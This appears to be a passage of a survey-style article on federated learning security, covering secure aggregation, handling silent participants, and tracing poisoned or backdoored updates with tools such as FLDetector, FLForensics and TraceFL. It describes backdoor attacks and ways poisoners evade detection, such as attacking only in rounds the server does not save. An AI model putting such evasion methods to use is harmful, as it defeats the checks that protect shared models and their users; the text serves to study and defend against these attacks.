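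Armadillo's main advantage is speed. It takes 3 rounds of messages for each sum. With 1,000 clients, ACORN-robust, an earlier protocol that also removes cheaters' updates from the total, has a 90% chance of finishing within 9 to 13 rounds, depending on how many clients are corrupt. More rounds also mean a longer wait in each, because fewer clients can be allowed to drop out per round. A protocol that can lose 10% of its clients in all can lose 3.3% in each of 3 rounds but only 1.1% in each of 9. In simulations, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds and ACORN-robust at least 203 to 341. Nobody had implemented ACORN-robust, so Ma and colleagues estimated how much computing it needs by counting operations.

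These tests used small models. On a recent Apple M4 chip, clients needed about 1 second of computing for 1,000 parameters and 15 seconds for 16,000. An old phone would take longer. In their paper on Flamingo, an earlier system, Ma and colleagues put the usual range of model sizes in federated learning at 1,000 to 500,000 parameters.

Armadillo also needs the server to be at worst honest-but-curious, meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. A dishonest server could send a helper an honest client's encrypted share with the wrong commitment. The helper's complaint would reveal the share, and with enough complaints the server could rebuild the client's key and read its update.

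Flamingo protects privacy even against a dishonest server, but it protects an honest server less against dishonest clients, who can shift the total by an amount they choose. An extension lets the server detect a wrong result but not identify who caused it. The server can discard the result and try again, but it may well include the same culprit again.

### When a false message leaves a trail

If a protocol stops when it detects cheating, any cheater can halt training. Joo, Hong and Shin (2026) measured how much damage this can do in *TIERSECAGG*. In their system, devices report to local "edge" servers, and each edge server takes a majority vote among its devices on whether a parameter should go up or down. A cloud server then combines the votes. To hide its vote from the cloud, each edge server adds a random mask and splits the result into shares, which all the edge servers forward. The cloud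 first runs one quick test on all the shares together. If an edge server hands out shares that do not fit on one curve, the test fails and the round aborts, but the test doesn't identify that server.

Joo and colleagues tried this with ten edge servers and a model that recognises six activities from motion-sensor data. When three servers sent malformed shares, every round aborted and accuracy was 18.9%, close to guessing. Without the test, accuracy was 90.1% under the same attack and 91.6% with no attack, so the test did far more harm than the attack it was meant to guard against.

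One proposed fallback is for the cloud to examine each edge server's shares separately, using error correction, when the joint test fails. If a server's shares fit no curve even after correction, the cloud excludes it from the round and marks it for removal, so the server is identified once instead of causing repeated aborts. The guarantee holds if fewer than a quarter of the edge servers are malicious. With ten servers, that allows up to two malicious ones, and the correction then tolerates two false forwarded shares and two missing ones. This prevents dishonest servers from framing an honest one by corrupting the shares they forward.

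The experiments did not use the fallback. The paper suggests that the fallback would have rescued the run with three malicious servers, but three out of ten is above the limit for which the paper proves its guarantee. A malicious edge server could also escape identification by sending a bad share to only one peer. The joint test would fail, but the separate examination would correct the error and the round would continue. The cloud cannot tell whether the sender or the forwarding peer introduced the error, so it identifies neither, and the sender can do the same in the next round.

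The fallback does not identify an edge server that sends nothing. The cloud simply treats its shares as missing and works around them.

### Why silence is not proof

A missing message leaves nothing to inspect, whereas other people can inspect a malformed share and, if the sender signed it, check who produced it.

Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel built this distinction into *PeerReview* (2007), a general system for accountability among networked computers. Each computer, or node, logs the messages it sends and receives in a form that makes tampering detectable. Other nodes, called its witnesses, collect the log and replay it through a correct copy of the software. If the node's recorded behaviour differs from the replay, the log is proof of a fault that every honest node can check, and PeerReview classes the node as exposed.

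A node that ignores a message or refuses to hand over its log is only suspected. The witnesses keep repeating the request through other nodes, and the suspicion lifts as soon as the node answers. Honest nodes never expose another honest node, and never suspect one forever, provided that repeated messages eventually get through. A node that never answers stays under suspicion, but nobody obtains proof against it.

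A slow network looks the same from outside as a refusal to send. Suppose the ten hospitals set a deadline of 60 seconds. The tenth hospital's update might be due to arrive after 61 seconds, or the hospital might have decided not to send it. At the deadline, the server has received the same messages in both cases, so any rule that blames the hospital in one must blame it in the other. A longer deadline has the same problem unless there is a guaranteed limit on network delays. An honest judge must never blame a party that followed the protocol, so it has to leave the question open. The server might also have received the update and denied receiving it.

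Repeating the request, as PeerReview does, helps distinguish a failed connection from deliberate withholding. A hospital whose connection failed can send its signed update later, by another route, while the other participants observe. If it still refuses after a week, they have good reason to suspect it. This works better for institutions than for phones, which may never reconnect. PeerReview's method of replaying logs is harder to apply to federated learning, because a witness would need access to a hospital's patient data to replay its training.

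A record of missed rounds can strengthen suspicion. If an honest hospital misses 5% of rounds, and each miss is independent, the chance that it misses exactly five out of ten is about 1 in 16,000. But real outages are not independent, since a broken router may stay broken for ten rounds. Even if outages were independent, about six of every 100,000 honest participants would have such a record by chance.

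### Quitting after seeing the result

A participant sometimes has a motive to send its message late or never because it already has what it wanted. Suppose two hospitals jointly compute a result without a trusted server, and each holds half of the final answer. Whichever receives the other's half first can read the result and disconnect without sending its own half, so the other hospital can't read the result.

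Richard Cleve proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips When Half the Processors Are Faulty* (1986) that protocol design cannot fully remove this problem. When two parties try to agree on a random bit using a protocol with *r* rounds, one of them can bias the honest party's bit by an amount at least proportional to 1/*r* just by quitting early. More rounds reduce this advantage but never eliminate it. The same holds for larger groups if half or more of the members may be dishonest. Armadillo avoids this limit by relying on a large honest majority among its helpers.

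In ordinary federated learning, a client sends its update before it sees the new model, so it gains little information by withholding it. Cleve's result applies more directly to small groups of institutions that train without a central server, where the last institution to act may see the outcome before the others do.

### Making silence expensive

Even if nobody can stop a participant from quitting, the others can make it pay. Iddo Bentov and Ranjit Kumaresan (2014) showed how in *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols*. Their building block is a deposit that one party can claim by publishing a particular secret before a deadline. If that party misses the deadline, the money goes back to the depositor.

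Suppose hospitals A and B each hold half of a result and each deposit €1,000. A can claim B's deposit by publishing A's half, and B can then claim A's deposit by publishing B's half. If both publish, neither loses money and both have the result. If B reads A's half and quits, A keeps B's €1,000. If A never publishes, both deposits are returned and neither hospital learns anything.

The payment depends only on whether a valid message appeared in time, so no judge has to decide why B was silent. But B also loses its €1,000 if a failed connection makes it miss the deadline. A longer deadline gives B time to find another connection, but it slows training. Google's next-word model took 3,000 rounds to train, and waiting an extra hour in each would add 125 days.

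A deposit must also be at least as large as what a saboteur would gain by spoiling a round, or it will not deter them. With a €1,000 deposit, an honest participant whose phone drops out of 8% of rounds would lose €80 a round on average, while a hospital that fails in 0.5% of rounds would lose €5. The penalty therefore falls hardest on people with poor connections. Deposits make most sense among a few reliable institutions, which could write much the same penalty into a contract.

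*DICE* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies deposits to federated learning on a blockchain. A customer pays for a model, workers train it on their own data, and validators, who must put down a deposit, or stake, check the updates and combine them. The paper lists "no response" among the ways a malicious participant may deviate, even when the cause is a network fault or a crash.

The system treats silence more mildly than that label suggests. Each stage has a time limit, which the system adjusts to how long the stage has recently taken. If too few participants respond in time, any active participant can end the task. The customer then either restarts it or takes the model as it stands and reclaims the unspent money. Enough silent participants can therefore end a paid project, and honest participants lose the pay they would have earned in later rounds.

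DICE destroys part of a validator's stake when the validator submits a result that conflicts with the one a randomly chosen committee adopts. In that case, the false message is evidence. If a validator goes silent, DICE instead locks its stake and earnings until it completes a set number of further checks without being caught cheating. A validator with a bad connection can return and recover its money, but one that has left for good never does. This is close to PeerReview's treatment of suspects, but adds a financial penalty. It still hurts honest validators whose hardware fails permanently or who find no new tasks to check.

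The lock applies to validators, who do not supply the training data. A worker that withholds an update mainly loses its pay for that round, which does little to deter a worker that has another reason to keep its data out of the model.

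## Can the sender of a poisoned update be identified?

A server has the best chance of identifying a poisoner when it can see each client's update separately, which secure aggregation prevents. It can check for poisoning during training, as updates arrive, or afterward, when someone notices that the finished model has made a suspicious mistake. Either way, it may wrongly identify an honest client as the poisoner because that client's data are unusual.

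### Limiting updates without naming anyone

The ten hospitals could blunt the −20 by taking the median or by capping the size of every update. Researchers have proposed several other rules for robust aggregation:

- The trimmed mean removes the *k* highest and *k* lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. With *k* = 1, the hospitals' server removes the −20 and one of the nine +1s, and the average becomes +1.
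- Krum keeps only the update that lies closest to its neighbours, and MultiKrum averages several such updates.
- FLAME groups updates by direction, drops the outliers and adds some noise.
- FLTrust requires the server to hold a small, clean dataset and compute its own update from it. Each client gets a trust score for how closely its update points the same way. The server scales all updates to the same length and weights them by score.

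These rules don't establish who did wrong. The trimmed mean threw out an honest +1 along with the −20. FLTrust can work without excluding anybody. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) reports a test in which all ten clients received a positive trust score in every round, with honest clients averaging 0.38 to 0.43 and malicious ones 0.16 to 0.29. The backdoor almost never worked unless all ten clients were malicious. A server could have set a threshold between the two groups, but an honest hospital with unusual patients might also fall below it.

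Robust aggregation also fails in many settings. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small colour photos (CIFAR-10), photos of fruit (ImageNet-Fruits) and tweets (Sentiment140). They simulated 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, for every dataset except ImageNet-Fruits, which had 40 clients, 8 of them malicious. For the image datasets, they made the data non-iid by giving half of the examples with a given label to one group of clients.

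The malicious clients used three attacks. In the scaling attack, they copy their own training examples, add a trigger such as a small mark, give the copies the label they want, and train on both sets. They can then multiply the update to give it more weight. ALIE, short for "a little is enough", uses the same doctored data, but the clients calculate the update by solving an optimisation problem. In the edge attack, the clients use no trigger and add unusual examples with a wrong label, such as unripe bananas labelled as cucumbers.

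Under plain averaging, the scaling attack on digits succeeded on 95% of marked inputs. Four robust aggregation rules, the trimmed mean, the median, FLTrust and FLAME, each cut this to 1.3% or less. On the small colour photos, FLTrust and FLAME barely helped, and the trimmed mean raised the attack's success rate from 68% to 95%. One plausible reason is that the 20 poisoners resembled one another more than the honest clients resembled one another, so trimming the extremes removed mostly honest values. All four rules left the success rate of the edge attack on clothing at 99% or higher.

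Newer defences do better in tests run by their developers. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) tested a backdoor attack adapted to their defence. It succeeded 99.67% of the time against MultiKrum, 32.84% against FLAME and 1.53% against their own method. Defences that rely on a majority of honest clients still weaken as that majority shrinks. In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), malicious clients kept 0.029% of the influence on the model when they made up 32% of the clients, and 1.36% when they made up 44%.

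*When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of federated systems that detect network intrusions, gives a reason to discount such figures. It argues that tests of trust-based defences often let the server's clean data overlap with the clients' data, or use filters built with knowledge of the attacker's trigger, though a real server would have neither advantage.

### Looking for clients who contradict themselves

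*FLDetector* (2022) proposes a way to identify poisoners during training. An honest client computes its updates from the same data by the same procedure each time, so the server should be able to predict the next update from the last one. For client *i* in round *t*, the prediction is

$$\hat g_t^{(i)} = g_{t-1}^{(i)} + \hat H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $g_{t-1}^{(i)}$ is the client's previous update, $w_t - w_{t-1}$ is how far the shared model has moved since, and $\hat H_t$ estimates how much updates change when the model moves. Suppose a hospital last sent +1.0 for some parameter, the parameter has risen by 0.5, and $\hat H_t$ is −0.4. The server predicts an update of 1.0 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the hospital's updates are far from the predictions over several rounds, the server flags it as malicious.

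Jia and colleagues tested FLDetector in their simulations. Against the scaling attack, it performed as follows:

| Data | Clients classified correctly | Honest clients flagged | Poisoners missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96% | 3 of 80 | 1 of 20 |
| Clothing | 87% | 11 of 80 | 2 of 20 |
| Fruit photos | 47.5% | 14 of 32 | 7 of 8 |
| Small colour photos | 40% | 43 of 80 | 17 of 20 |
| Tweets | 2% | 78 of 80 | 20 of 20 |

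A server that flagged nobody would classify 80% of the clients correctly, because 80% are honest. FLDetector exceeded that accuracy in only two of the fifteen combinations of dataset and attack, the digit and clothing cases above.

Under the ALIE attack, FLDetector misclassified every client on three of the datasets. It separated the poisoners from the honest clients perfectly but swapped the labels, so the poisoners' updates must have been easier to predict than the honest clients' updates. That is quite possible if an attacker calculates its updates by a fixed rule.

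The test was harder than the one FLDetector's designers had used. They had multiplied the attackers' updates by 100, while Jia and colleagues used a factor of 1 because it made the poisoners harder to detect and the attack still worked. With a factor of 1, a poisoner trains on doctored data but otherwise follows the procedure honestly, which FLDetector by design cannot detect. Neil Gong co-wrote both papers, so the scores are unlikely to come from a misunderstanding of FLDetector.

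### Why honest clients look guilty

The 43 honest clients flagged on the colour photos had behaved consistently. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover* that FLDetector uses the same $\hat H_t$ for all clients. A shared estimate suits clients with similar data, and FLDetector's mathematical proof assumes iid data. If one hospital treats children and the others treat adults, its updates will change differently as the model changes, and the server will mispredict them round after round.

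An honest client's updates can also look malicious if some of its data is of low quality. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) calls such clients "unreliable" and uses each client's recent and long-run history of updates to tell them from attackers. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning*, also argue that existing defences struggle to distinguish honest outliers from malicious updates. In their method, the server sends clients test queries and judges each client by its responses.

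Another remedy is to collect evidence over many rounds before excluding anyone. *FedTrident* (2026), a system in which vehicles jointly learn to classify road conditions, keeps a rating for each vehicle. The rating rises when a detector finds the vehicle's update acceptable and falls when it doesn't, and a vehicle whose rating drops below a minimum is blacklisted. This works well against random errors. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of honest updates at random, and rises and falls are equal in size, an honest vehicle gains on average 19 points for each one it loses. But errors caused by non-iid data affect the same participants repeatedly, so the children's hospital would lose points in every round and be blacklisted, just as an attacker would.

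A server can also give a reason for each exclusion, which the excluded client can dispute. In *SHERPA*, Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues measure how much each input feature contributes to the predictions of each client's model, then group clients with similar patterns. The server can then tell a client that its model ignores features that matter for a certain class. The researchers report detecting up to 98% of poisoners even when 80% of clients were malicious, but they tested only attacks that change labels. An honest client with different data may also rely on different features, but it would at least know what it had to explain to the server.

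### Working back from a bad prediction

FLForensics, which Jia and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, starts after training, when somebody has found an input that the model gets wrong in a suspicious way. They call it the first forensic method for federated learning, but this is debatable because *FLTracer* (2023) had already described itself as the first framework for tracing attacks, and Malandrino and Chiasserini had traced a bad decision to a client in 2021.

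During training, the server saves the shared model and every client's update at checkpoints, by default every ten rounds. Suppose the trained model labels a marked photo of a green car as a bird. The task is then to identify the clients whose updates caused the error.

It measures the mistake by the loss, $\ell(x, y; w)$, which is low when the model *w* is confident that the input *x* (the marked car) has the label *y* (bird). Training on poisoned updates lowered this loss, and a first-order approximation splits the total fall into one term per round:

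$$\ell(x,y;w_0)-\ell(x,y;w_R)\approx-\sum_{t}\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)^\top(w_{t+1}-w_t)$$

The gradient, $\nabla\ell$, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a step against the gradient makes the model surer that the car is a bird. To score client *i*, the server replaces the model's actual step with the step that the client's update alone would have caused:

$$s_i=-\sum_{t\in\Omega,\; i\in C_t}\alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)^\top g_t^{(i)}$$

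Here $\Omega$ is the set of checkpoints, $C_t$ the clients that took part in round $t$, $\alpha_t$ the learning rate (which sets the size of each step) and $g_t^{(i)}$ client $i$'s update. The server first scales every update to length 1, so that a client does not score higher just for sending a larger update.

For a model with two parameters, a gradient of (−3, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1, a client that sent (0.8, −0.6) gets a score of −0.1 × (−2.4 − 0.6) = 0.3 for that checkpoint, because its update pushed the model towards the mistake. A client that sent (−0.6, 0.8) gets −0.1 × (1.8 + 0.8) = −0.26, because its update pushed the model away from it.

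This score alone isn't enough, because an honest participant may score almost as high as the poisoner. A birdwatcher with thousands of bird photos, for example, teaches the model to answer "bird" more readily for any picture, including the marked car. The server therefore calculates a second score, $s_i'$, with the same formula but with a non-target input *x′* in place of the car, by default random noise labelled as a bird. The birdwatcher's updates make the model more likely to call even noise a bird, while the poisoner's updates mostly affect pictures with the mark.

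The server then groups clients with similar pairs of scores using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points without needing the number of clusters in advance. Any cluster whose average $s_i$ is positive becomes a suspect. For each suspect cluster, the server divides the average $s_i'$ by the average $s_i$. It flags the cluster if this ratio is no higher than the same ratio for all suspects pooled together.

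In this example, each client stands for a cluster of similar ones. The cat owner is an honest client with few bird photos.

| Client | Score on the marked car, *s* | Score on noise, *s′* | Ratio *s′*/*s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoner | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Birdwatcher | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.33 |
| Cat owner | −0.1 | 0 | not a suspect |

The pooled ratio for the poisoner and the birdwatcher is (0.1 + 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. The server flags the poisoner, whose ratio of 0.11 is below the pooled ratio, and clears the birdwatcher, whose ratio of 1.33 is above it.

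The threshold is the pooled ratio, a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, so at least one suspect cluster always falls at or below it. The server therefore flags somebody whenever there is a suspect, even if nobody poisoned the model. If the model had simply confused a car with a bird, the birdwatcher would be the only suspect, the pooled ratio would be 1.33, and the server would flag the birdwatcher.

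For this case, Jia and colleagues propose that the server treat the mistake as an ordinary error and stop if the ratio of every suspect cluster lies between 0.2 and 5. This check would clear the birdwatcher, while the poisoner's 0.11 would still trigger the search. It correctly classified 96% of attack inputs and 98% of ordinary mistakes in a trial with 50 of each.

The published rule has a smaller gap for clients that fit into no cluster. The server compares their individual ratios with the threshold without first requiring a positive score *s*. If the cat owner were such an outlier, its ratio would be 0 / −0.1 = 0, which is below 0.6, so the server would flag it even though its updates had pushed against the mistake. Requiring a positive *s* for outliers too would fix this.

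### How often it is right

FLForensics classified between 95% and 100% of the clients correctly in all fifteen combinations of dataset and attack. Counting clients once per combination, it wrongly flagged 6 of 1,056 honest clients and missed 3 of 264 poisoners. All the false accusations were on the tweets and the fruit photos. A version that used only the score on the bad input wrongly flagged 10 of the 80 honest clients on the colour photos, so the second score matters.

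FLForensics also performed well in harder settings. When 40% of the clients were malicious, it missed 5% of them and flagged no honest client. With more non-iid data, where 70% of each label's examples were in one group, it missed 15% of the poisoners but still flagged no honest client. It mostly worked when the server used robust aggregation, although it flagged 8 of the 80 honest clients when the server used FLAME against the edge attack. It also worked when only a tenth of the clients took part in each round, provided that the server saved every round. However, each dataset's results come from a single bad input picked at random, so some of the perfect scores may be partly due to luck.

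In the fifteen main combinations, its highest false accusation rate was 3 of 80 honest clients, for the edge attack on tweets. That test had 20 poisoners among 100 clients, so 3 of the 23 accused were innocent. If the same rates applied to 1,000 clients with 10 poisoners, the server would flag about 37 innocent clients and 10 guilty ones. Jia and colleagues did not test fewer than 10% malicious clients, arguing that such small groups have little effect.

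The checkpoints for the colour photos took up 15.22 gigabytes for 100 clients over 150 rounds. The model was tiny, at about one megabyte per update. A model with a billion parameters, at four bytes each, would need roughly 60 terabytes for the same 100 clients and 150 rounds. For the scaling attack, 50 checkpoints gave the same perfect results as 150, and ten gave 97% accuracy with 3 honest clients flagged.

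Jia and colleagues also prove that poisoners have a smaller gap between *s′* and *s* than honest clients do. For the proof, they define a poisoner as a client whose update lowers the loss on the attacker's input at every checkpoint by at least as much as any honest client's update does. This definition excludes attackers that behave honestly some of the time, and they acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in practice.

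### Attackers who hold back

The paper therefore also tests poisoners that try to avoid detection. These are some of the results for the scaling attack on the colour photos:

| What the 20 poisoners do | Marked inputs that fool the model | Poisoners missed | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in every round | 68% | 0 | 0 of 80 |
| Attack every 5 rounds | 73% | 0 | 0 of 80 |
| Attack every 10 rounds | 12% | 0 | 10 of 80 |
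| Attack each round with probability 0.5 | 55% | 2 | 1 of 80 |
| Attack each round with probability 0.2 | 20% | 7 | 1 of 80 |
| Put the trigger in a random place | 10% | 6 | 0 of 80 |
| Use a trigger of 2 × 2 pixels | 0.1% | 20 | 10 of 80 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack that escapes detection does little damage, which is mostly true in their tests. With the 2 × 2 trigger, for example, the server missed every poisoner and flagged ten innocent clients, but the attack failed anyway.

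The method is weakest against the attack with a probability of 0.2, where the server missed a third of the poisoners and one in five marked inputs still fooled the model. That success rate may be enough for someone trying to get a forged payment past a fraud detector.

None of these tests covers an attacker that knows which rounds the server saves. If the server saves every tenth round, a poisoner could behave honestly in those rounds and attack in the others, and its stored updates would look clean. Choosing the saved rounds at random and keeping the choice secret would make this much harder.

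FLForensics also depends on the attack having a specific target. It failed when attackers wanted the model to make mistakes of every kind, because the attack singled out no particular input and the two scores could not separate attackers from honest clients. It did better when attackers altered the images but kept the correct labels, classifying 95% of the clients correctly but flagging 5 of the 80 honest ones.

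### A test with ten clients

*FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) tested both methods on a different offence, in which some clients trained a language model on text they weren't licensed to use. The text's owner had hidden a statistical watermark in it. The clients otherwise followed the protocol, so neither method was designed for this kind of misconduct.

FLForensics flagged nobody when three of ten clients were offenders. By default, its clusters need at least seven members, so three offenders could not form one. Jia and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with the 40 clients in their fruit test, and got around it by entering every client's scores twice. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the clustering algorithm with one that works for small groups, FLForensics caught between 33% and 100% of the offenders, depending on the set-up, but it also flagged about a fifth of the innocent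 clients. FLDetector caught no offenders and flagged 14% to 24% of the innocent clients.

The ten hospitals would therefore have to change the settings before using FLForensics, and its scores with 100 clients are weak evidence of how well it would work with ten.

In the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues found another source of false accusations. When they applied the watermark detector directly to each client's model, it flagged at least 57% of the innocent clients. The shared model had absorbed the watermark from the offenders in earlier rounds, and every client then started training from it. The researchers correct for this by subtracting the shared model's score, so that each client is judged only on what its update added. Similarly, a server that inspects whole models for poisoning may find the backdoor in all of them.

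### Tracing a prediction through the network

TraceFL splits up a single prediction among the clients. Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *TraceFL*, use the fact that each neuron in the shared model is a weighted average of the corresponding neurons in the clients' models. (A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results.) The server feeds the input through the shared model and records what goes into each neuron. It then calculates how much of each neuron's output is due to each client:

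$$T_k=\sum_{j}\beta_j\,c_j\,p_k\sum_i w_{k,j}^{i}\,z_j^{i}$$

For client *k* and neuron *j*, $z_j^i$ are the neuron's inputs, $w_{k,j}^i$ are the client's weights, and $p_k$ is the client's share of the data. The gradient $c_j$ measures how much the final prediction depends on that neuron, and $\beta_j$ gives later layers more importance.

Suppose a server averages the weights of two hospitals with equal amounts of data, and one neuron has inputs of 2 and 1. Hospital A's weights for that neuron are 0.9 and 0.1, and hospital B's are 0.1 and 0.3. A contributes 0.5 × (1.8 + 0.1) = 0.95 to the neuron's output and B contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.25. These add up to 1.2, the exact output of the averaged neuron. If the gradient of the prediction with respect to that output is 0.5, A's score is 0.475 and B's is 0.125. The server adds up each client's scores over all neurons and ranks the clients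 by their totals.

Gill and colleagues tested TraceFL on wrong predictions by giving one client in ten mislabelled data. TraceFL gave the faulty client the highest score in 99.3% of cases, averaged over 18 settings that included medical scans and text. An earlier tool, FedDebug, which looks for the client whose neurons respond differently from the others', identified the faulty client in 32% of cases on the image tasks. TraceFL took 3.7 seconds per search on average and needed no change to the training.

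These figures measure something narrower than TraceFL's ability to establish guilt. TraceFL always ranks some client highest, even when none is faulty, but the test always contained exactly one faulty client. For correct predictions, Gill and colleagues count the result as accurate if the top client holds data with the predicted label. If the model makes an innocent mistake, the top client may again be the birdwatcher. TraceFL also divides credit only among the clients whose models went into the latest average. A poisoner who last took part thirty rounds earlier would not appear, though FLForensics could still find it in the saved checkpoints. TraceFL works for models that sort inputs into classes, and may not apply directly to models that generate text.

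### Repairing the model

Once the server has a list of suspects, it can retrain without them. For the edge attack on the colour photos, FLForensics missed 2 of the 20 poisoners. Retraining without the other 18 cut the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6% and raised ordinary accuracy from 81.9% to 82.8%. An imperfect list can therefore be good enough to repair the model, but a list used to justify penalties needs to be more accurate.

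Retraining from scratch makes every honest client repeat all its work. FedRecover avoids most of this work by having the server estimate the honest clients' new updates from their old ones. It uses the same kind of prediction as FLDetector, but with a separate $\hat H$ for each client, because Cao and colleagues found that a shared one could make the recovered model almost useless. The server asks clients for real updates only in the first and last rounds, at regular intervals in between, and whenever an estimate looks too large.

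In one test with digits, 40 malicious clients planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover and full retraining both cut the backdoor's success rate to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on ordinary inputs. FedRecover reduced the clients' work by 88% on average, and it also succeeded when the list of suspects contained some errors.

FedRecover needs the updates from every round. For the colour photos, which took 1,500 rounds, they would take up about 150 gigabytes instead of 15. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) criticises recovery methods for relying on the complete history and going back to the initial model.

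### What the server must have

Someone has to notice a bad prediction before it can be traced. An attacker with a backdoor decides when to use it, and a wrong prediction on one marked photo among millions may pass for an ordinary error. The server can also look for malicious clients during training, without waiting for a bad prediction. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes that the server build an artificial dataset from the sequence of past shared models and use it to tell honest clients from malicious ones.

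The server must also keep individual updates. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) observes that forensic methods for federated learning typically assume such records exist. Secure aggregation would prevent the server from making them, so identifying a cheater would require other methods. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the checkpoints create a new risk, because anyone who breaks into the server after training would find old updates that the server could otherwise have deleted. The hospitals would accept a lasting privacy risk in return for being able to trace an attack.

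Finally, FLForensics and FedRecover both assume an honest server. A dishonest server could frame the fourth hospital by writing a poisoned update into the hospital's saved records and running FLForensics correctly on them. This would produce a false accusation, unless the hospital had signed the updates it sent.

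## Can a cheater be named when individual updates are hidden?

FLDetector, FLForensics and TraceFL all use individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. If the server sees only the ten hospitals' total of −11, it cannot tell which hospital cheated.

Researchers have looked for ways to identify some cheaters while keeping individual updates hidden. Clients can prove that their hidden updates obey a limit, or sign their messages so that there is evidence in a dispute. The server can also use the summed updates of several smaller groups to work out who is responsible. These methods catch different offences and reveal very different amounts about honest clients.

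### Proving that a hidden update is small

Input validation lets a server check that an update obeys a stated rule, such as a maximum size, without seeing the update. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) adds it to secure aggregation in two versions, ACORN-detect and ACORN-robust.

In both, a client sends its masked update with two commitments, one to the update and one to the total of its masks, which the paper calls its key. A commitment is a short number that fixes a value without revealing it, so the client can't change the value later. The client also attaches zero-knowledge proofs that the masked update equals the committed update plus the committed key, and that the update stays within the limit.

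These proofs don't stop a client from lying about its masks. Take the three clients with updates 4, 7 and 9, whose pairwise masks should cancel. Client 3 should use a key of −8, but it uses −3 instead:

| Client | Update | Correct key | Key used | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | −8 | −3 | 6 |
| Sum | 20 | 0 | 5 | 25 |

Client 3's proofs all hold, because 9 is within the limit and 9 − 3 is 6. Yet the total is 25, as if client 3 had sent an update of 14. With a bigger lie about its key, it could shift the total by any amount.

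ACORN-detect closes this gap with a joint proof. The server can merge the clients' key commitments into one commitment to the sum of the keys, without opening any of them. The clients then jointly prove that this sum equals the one the server computed during unmasking. Here the committed keys add up to 5 but the server's sum is 0, so the proof fails and the round aborts. The failure shows that a client lied about its key, but not which of the three did.

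Bell and colleagues write that ACORN-detect cannot attribute misbehaviour to an individual client. This slightly understates what the protocol can do, since each client sends its own proofs with its message and the server can see whose proofs fail. But a saboteur who understands the protocol would choose a lie that only the joint proof detects, and could force round after round to abort without being identified.

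ACORN-robust can identify the liar because both clients that share a mask must commit to it, and the server compares the two commitments. To arrive at a key of −3, client 3 might claim that the mask it shares with client 2 is 1, while client 2 has committed to 6. As long as one of the pair is honest, the server can identify the cheater and drop its update from the sum. Two cheaters who shared a mask could commit to the same false value, so clients must commit to their secrets before they learn who their partners are. The server also has to repeat the exclusion several times, so ACORN-robust needs many more rounds of messages than Armadillo.

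With ACORN-robust, an honest server is sure to get a valid sum if cheating and dropout stay within set limits. Bell and colleagues prove this protocol secure only when the server follows it, but their proof for ACORN-detect also covers a dishonest server.

Identifying cheats also costs bandwidth. For 1,000 clients and about 262,000 parameters, Bell and colleagues give these figures for each client's traffic:

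| | 5% cheat and 5% drop out | 33% cheat and 33% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 705 KB | 705 KB |
| ACORN-detect | 1,032 KB | 1,064 KB |
| ACORN-robust | 1,350 KB | 14 MB |

Earlier systems required far more communication. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) can enforce any rule the server chooses, not only a size limit, and remove the updates that break it. But it relies on clients to check one another's updates. With 100 clients and only 10,000 parameters, each client sends and receives 94 megabytes, compared with 365 kilobytes for ACORN-robust.

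*Aion* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses no zero-knowledge proofs. Each client adds a single mask that must be small compared with the model, so the parties combining the updates can check the size of the masked update directly. But a small mask hides less. If it can change each number by at most a tenth, anyone who sees the masked update knows every number to within about a tenth.

### What a size limit lets through

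A valid proof shows that an update is small, but a small update can still be harmful. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) give the example of cars reporting their speed to *Prio*, a system for collecting private statistics. Prio can reject a report of 100,000 km/h if the maximum allowed value is 200, but a car going 50 can still claim to be going 150.

A size limit is even weaker for model updates, because the damage depends mostly on their direction. In the two-parameter example for FLForensics, the update that pushed the model towards the attacker's mistake and the one that pushed it away both have length 1, so any limit on length accepts both or rejects both.

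Size limits still help because they stop one client from overwriting the model with a single enormous update. One study that Bell and colleagues cite concluded that a size limit is enough to protect deployed systems against attacks meant to degrade the model's overall performance. Another found that attackers still succeed if they target rare inputs and keep attacking over many rounds. The edge attack, which got past robust aggregation on the clothing pictures, also relies on rare inputs.

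Input validation is much better at avoiding false accusations. An honest client's software shrinks any oversized update to the limit before sending it, so a hospital with unusual patients passes as easily as any other. A failed proof is therefore strong evidence that the client broke the rule or that its software malfunctioned. But the rule limits only the update's size, so a poisoner who stays within the limit can also produce a valid proof.

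### Aborting with a name

If a protocol can only abort when something goes wrong, any participant can stop it without being identified. *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort* (Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas, 2014) sets out a stronger guarantee for joint computations on private data. The computation may still fail, but if it does, all honest parties learn that it failed and identify the same corrupt party.

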